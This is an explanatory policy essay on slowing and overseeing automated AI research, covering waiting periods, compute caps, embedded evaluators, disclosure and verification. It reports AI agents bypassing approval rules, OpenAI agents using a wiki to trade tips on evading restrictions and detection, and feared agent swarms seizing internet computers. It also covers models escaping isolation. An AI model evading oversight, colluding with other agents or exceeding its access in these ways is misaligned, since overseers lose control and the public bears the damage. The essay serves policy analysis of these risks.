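Approval slows research proportionally more when the rest of the work is faster. If a research cycle takes 20 days and approval adds two, the cycle becomes 10 percent longer. If agents cut the cycle to two days, the same approval doubles its length. Managers will therefore be tempted to shorten approval as automation advances, which is also when approval matters most.

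The rule can fail even if everyone follows it. Suppose ten reviewers can each properly examine five proposals a day, and agents submit 500 in a day. Either 450 proposals wait, or each gets a tenth of the attention it needs. Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need if they stop doing the research themselves. Agents might also bypass the rule, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests, so a developer would have to monitor its chips for unauthorised training runs.

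### Computing power reserved for safety

A developer could set aside a fixed share of its computing power for alignment, monitoring and security. This would help if automation speeds up safety research less than other research. It would also modestly slow progress in capabilities. In the growth model from economics, moving a fifth of the chips from capabilities research to safety slows that progress by up to about a fifth, because experiments and automated researchers both need chips.

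In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment over the next four years. The promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, so if the company's total tripled in a year, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent.

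Companies could also meet a target by relabelling their work. Training models on human ratings of their answers was alignment research, but it also made the first AI assistants commercially useful, so a developer could count similar work as either alignment research or commercial work. To check the labels, an outsider would have to look at individual projects. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power before METR had reached a conclusion.

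Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could instead support safety research with tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power if companies' own incentives prove too weak. This would cost taxpayers money but avoid arguments about how a company classifies its projects.

### Waiting periods and compute caps

Developers often use their newest models for research before releasing them. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a limit on this practice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wording appears to let the company use the new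 model for safety research in the meantime.

Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He does not want to stop the routine ways companies have used AI for years, such as to write code that filters data.

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, and Ord's analysis shows that this can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, where each round makes software 50 percent better, 12 rounds a year improve it about 130-fold. If developers had to wait 60 days before using each new model to help build the next, they could complete about six rounds a year, for an 11-fold improvement. A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds, for a fivefold improvement.

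The limit also gets stronger as research accelerates. If the pace has doubled, a 75-day-old model is about five months of ordinary progress behind the newest one. At ten times the ordinary pace, it is about two years behind.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, considers the idea promising but too weak. The group modeled a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Even then, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by a median of only about two months, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the group has revised its forecasts sharply before. A plausible reason for the small effect is that researchers can still use the previous model while they wait.

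The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" creates the largest loophole. Suppose a model must be 10 percent better than the last one to trigger the wait. A company that made a 9 percent improvement every two weeks would never have to wait, but after a year its models would be more than nine times as good. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait could close this loophole.

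#### Limiting chips instead of models

Lifland's group would rather cap the total computing power a company may use for AI research. In the growth model, halving both the chips for experiments and the chips that run AI researchers cuts research effort in half. If there is no penalty for doing more research at once, progress is half as fast at any given level of software.

However, a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate without new chips would still accelerate under a fixed cap, only more slowly. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the AI workforce at a constant size, and companies would resist each reduction.

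Amodei sees more promise in blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. Unlike a cap, which would slow safe and dangerous models alike, this could avoid delaying safe ones. But somebody has to judge whether each model is safe enough, and Lifland expects such judgements to be contested because risk assessment is so poorly developed. A cap needs less judgement about safety, though inspectors would have to agree on what counts as research.

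Chan and colleagues add that companies could run some automated research systems only in isolated environments, such as networks with no internet connection. This would make it harder for a model to escape or for a thief to copy it. But agents would lose access to new papers and software unless someone brought these in, and each connection used to do so would weaken the isolation. A company would have to guard the model closely either way, because a thief could use the automated researcher without any limits.

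### Regular disclosure of acceleration

A report on how fast research is moving does not slow anyone directly. It gives governments and rivals evidence for deciding whether to act, which is why visibility comes first among the priorities of Chan and colleagues, ahead of steering AI development and helping society adapt. They want companies to report on three subjects:

- Whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The most useful figures would show how a company divides its research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for AI researchers. Economists need these figures for better estimates of the returns to research.
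- Whether one has begun. Companies would report the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- Whether people are still in control. This covers how a company decides to widen its internal use of a model, where it relies on models for high-stakes research decisions, and what has gone wrong.

Some companies already publish parts of this, but they choose what to measure and when, and they can leave out bad news. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) gives more detail on the German wiki incident that OpenAI had kept quiet. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange tips on avoiding restrictions and detection. Amodei would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly and to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model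 or deploy one internally.

The main drawback is the risk of losing trade secrets, which Salvaggio reports as the reason for the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic. A company could give the full figures to a government agency or an auditor and publish a summary. The public would then have to trust the agency or auditor, but rivals could not copy the company's methods.

Reports due at fixed intervals can also arrive too late, because more progress happens between them as research speeds up. A disclosure rule could tie reports to progress instead, for instance by requiring one whenever a company's best model gains a set number of points on a capabilities index.

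### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Ball's private verification bodies would check from outside whether a company's reports are true. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) proposed placing evaluators from organisations such as METR inside each frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

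Some banking regulators set a precedent by placing supervisors inside the banks they oversee. Chan and colleagues also mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Someone present every day can notice changes that a yearly audit would miss, such as agents gaining access to a new system.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, without waiting for other companies. Nolan reports that the evaluators have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. By the end of November, Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with them. Their first reports will be a good test of that promise, particularly if they contain the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

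The arrangement has other weaknesses. More people would have access to the company's secrets. There may be too few qualified evaluators, since METR needed 11 weeks to assess a single company. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the staff do. The company can also end the evaluators' access as long as it is voluntary.

Evaluators can publish alarming findings but cannot stop a training run. Amodei therefore wants governments to be able to block both public releases and internal training or deployment if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He would set out the procedure in advance to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power, despite what he calls many huge problems with it, because otherwise companies would weigh the risks of their own work.

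### The calls to slow down

In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors. Anthropic was not yet calling for the slowdown itself. Favaro and Clark had argued for this verifiable option to pause in their essay for the company's Anthropic Institute.

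By September, Amodei wanted to use it. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

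Under his proposal, which he calls "pacing", companies would take enough time to align and protect each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training and technical progress would continue. The first part of his plan is embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting where everyone's interests coincide, such as on a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

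Amodei did not support earlier calls for a pause, such as the one in 2023, because he did not see what researchers would do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and act over long periods, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

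#### How much time is enough?

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits.

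The length of the American lead limits how much time a slowdown can add for safety work. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and cut their pace in half, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies would catch up after 16 months, during which the American companies would make as much progress as they normally make in eight. The slowdown would therefore give the American companies eight extra months for safety work, the same length as their original lead. A longer slowdown would require China's agreement, a larger lead, or some way to slow Chinese companies too.

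Amodei would keep American limits on exports of advanced chips for this reason. The example may also be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down somewhat if the Americans did. But with those limits in place, the United States would be trying to persuade China to cooperate while denying it chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the Americans wanted safety or advantage.

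#### What developers have done since

Besides admitting evaluators, Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up while progress accelerated, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The group estimates that delaying the pretraining run would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

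The six-week delay probably does so little because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and agents could spend those weeks finding better methods to use in the run. The company still gives up something, since customers will wait longer for the new model. The delay is more valuable as practice, because staff may learn how much slower the work goes and where they are tempted to make exceptions.

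Other developers have agreed with parts of the plan. Brakel wrote in late September that OpenAI's chief executive had also proposed on-site inspectors. Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory standards six days before Amodei's essay. But an inspector can confirm that a company is moving very fast and still not slow it down, so supporting inspectors is much weaker evidence of restraint than delaying a model.

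### Warning while racing

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the pause commitment that the company dropped in February. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object for the same reason.

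Some people who worked on the models agree. Jacob Coxon did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned the week Amodei's first essay was published. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Amodei answers that a leading company can start a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this recruiting effect is real but does not make up for the drawbacks. In his view, Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and even the best safety practices are still far too weak.

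Anthropic's other defence, like Pachocki's, is that the field would carry on if Anthropic slowed down alone. But Amodei makes two concessions that weaken the argument for staying in front. He writes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works, though with less force, for a company that is not in the lead.

A company can also act first without slowing down alone. If each of five developers promised to halve its research computing power once the other four had made the same promise, none would risk falling behind the others, and the fifth promise would commit all five to the cut. Anthropic's June position resembles this, but Favaro and Clark described what they expected the company to do, not what it had committed to. A firm promise of this kind would be better evidence of good faith than another warning. A leading company would also give up less by making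 one than by following Howard's proposal that the leader abstain from using its best model.

Companies may need government help even if they all want to slow down. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. For instance, rivals that agree to delay their products could break competition law, whatever their motive.

### Why a joint slowdown is hard to verify

An inspector with access to a company's data centres would have little trouble detecting a large training run. Suppose the company owns a million AI chips and uses 100,000 of them for 90 days to train its next model, a total of 9 million chip-days. The inspector would find a tenth of the company's chips working on one job for three months.

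Research on algorithms is easier to hide. An experiment that uses a thousandth of the training run's computing power needs 9,000 chip-days, so 900 chips, less than 0.1% of the company's chips, could finish it in ten days. An inspector might notice the total computing power used by many such experiments but would be unlikely to find any particular one.

Automated research makes this harder. An agent that improves a training method runs on the same chips, and does much the same kind of computing, as an agent that repairs a customer's website, so someone who could see only how busy the chips were could not tell them apart. The result of the research may be a few lines of code, which a researcher can remember or take to another company. A developer could also obey a ban on large training runs while collecting better methods, then use them all when the ban ended.

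Inspectors could still check several signals:

- The number of chips in each data centre, how much electricity they use, and how long large jobs last.
- How a company divides its chips among training, experiments, its own agents and customers. Inspectors could compare the customers' share with the company's sales, to see whether it was passing off research as customer use.
- Which models its researchers and agents use. Access records would show whether a new model had done research during a waiting period.
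- How much of the research models complete with only high-level supervision.
- How quickly new models improve on independent tests. This would reveal a breach only months later, and not at all if the company kept the model secret.
- What employees report, if the law protects them when they speak to inspectors.

A rule is easier to verify if it covers something inspectors can count or identify. A waiting period applies to a particular model, so embedded evaluators could check it from access records. A cap on research computing power is harder to verify because inspectors have to classify the work, but they would probably notice large violations. A ban on looking for better algorithms would be nearly impossible to enforce.

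Checks between rival countries are harder still, since neither would welcome the other's evaluators into its companies. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that could independently confirm how a country uses its chips. He argues that it could make a future agreement between the United States and China possible. Ideally, such a system would keep a data centre's code and data secret while showing that the centre was not training a large model. It would have to resist tampering by a government that controlled the building, and it could not cover chips that inspectors did not know about.

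Chan and colleagues recommend preparing such tools early, which does not commit anyone to a slowdown. Without the tools, each side would have to trust that the other was slowing down, and a company or country that kept its promise could lose its lead to one that did not.

### What governments have asked for

On September 21, 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission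 had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The list Finland published included neither the United States nor China, though an agreement to slow down would depend on both. The call also does not mention automated research or set a limit on the pace of progress. Testing "before deployment" could miss the most important stage if governments take that to mean before release to customers, because a model can speed up its developer's research months before release.

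The Future of Life Institute called this a good start but wanted more. Brakel noted that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe. He also warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability. Amodei agrees, writing that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He adds that American states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law. Leaders called for pacing at the UN later that week. The institute's Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but asked for practical solutions.

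A smaller group made more detailed promises in Paris on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering growing autonomy and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to follow safety standards throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation. These standards could cover internal use, but the declaration leaves them to national authorities. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word.

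The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters identified the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord covers American developers that did not sign the Paris declaration. Its value will depend largely on those standards, because without them a company that chooses and pays its own auditor could also choose an easy test.

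The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would give officials some practice in sharing information, but it would not limit research.

Binding law is further behind. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all leave the gaps in reporting on internal use that Chan and colleagues identified. China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. None of these measures caps how much research a company may automate.

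Because limits may come late or fail, Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare for very fast AI progress. They recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control. They also recommend better medical defences against engineered viruses. Governments could use AI to respond faster, but they would need safeguards against abusing it, and citizens would need access to AI good enough to detect and challenge abuse.
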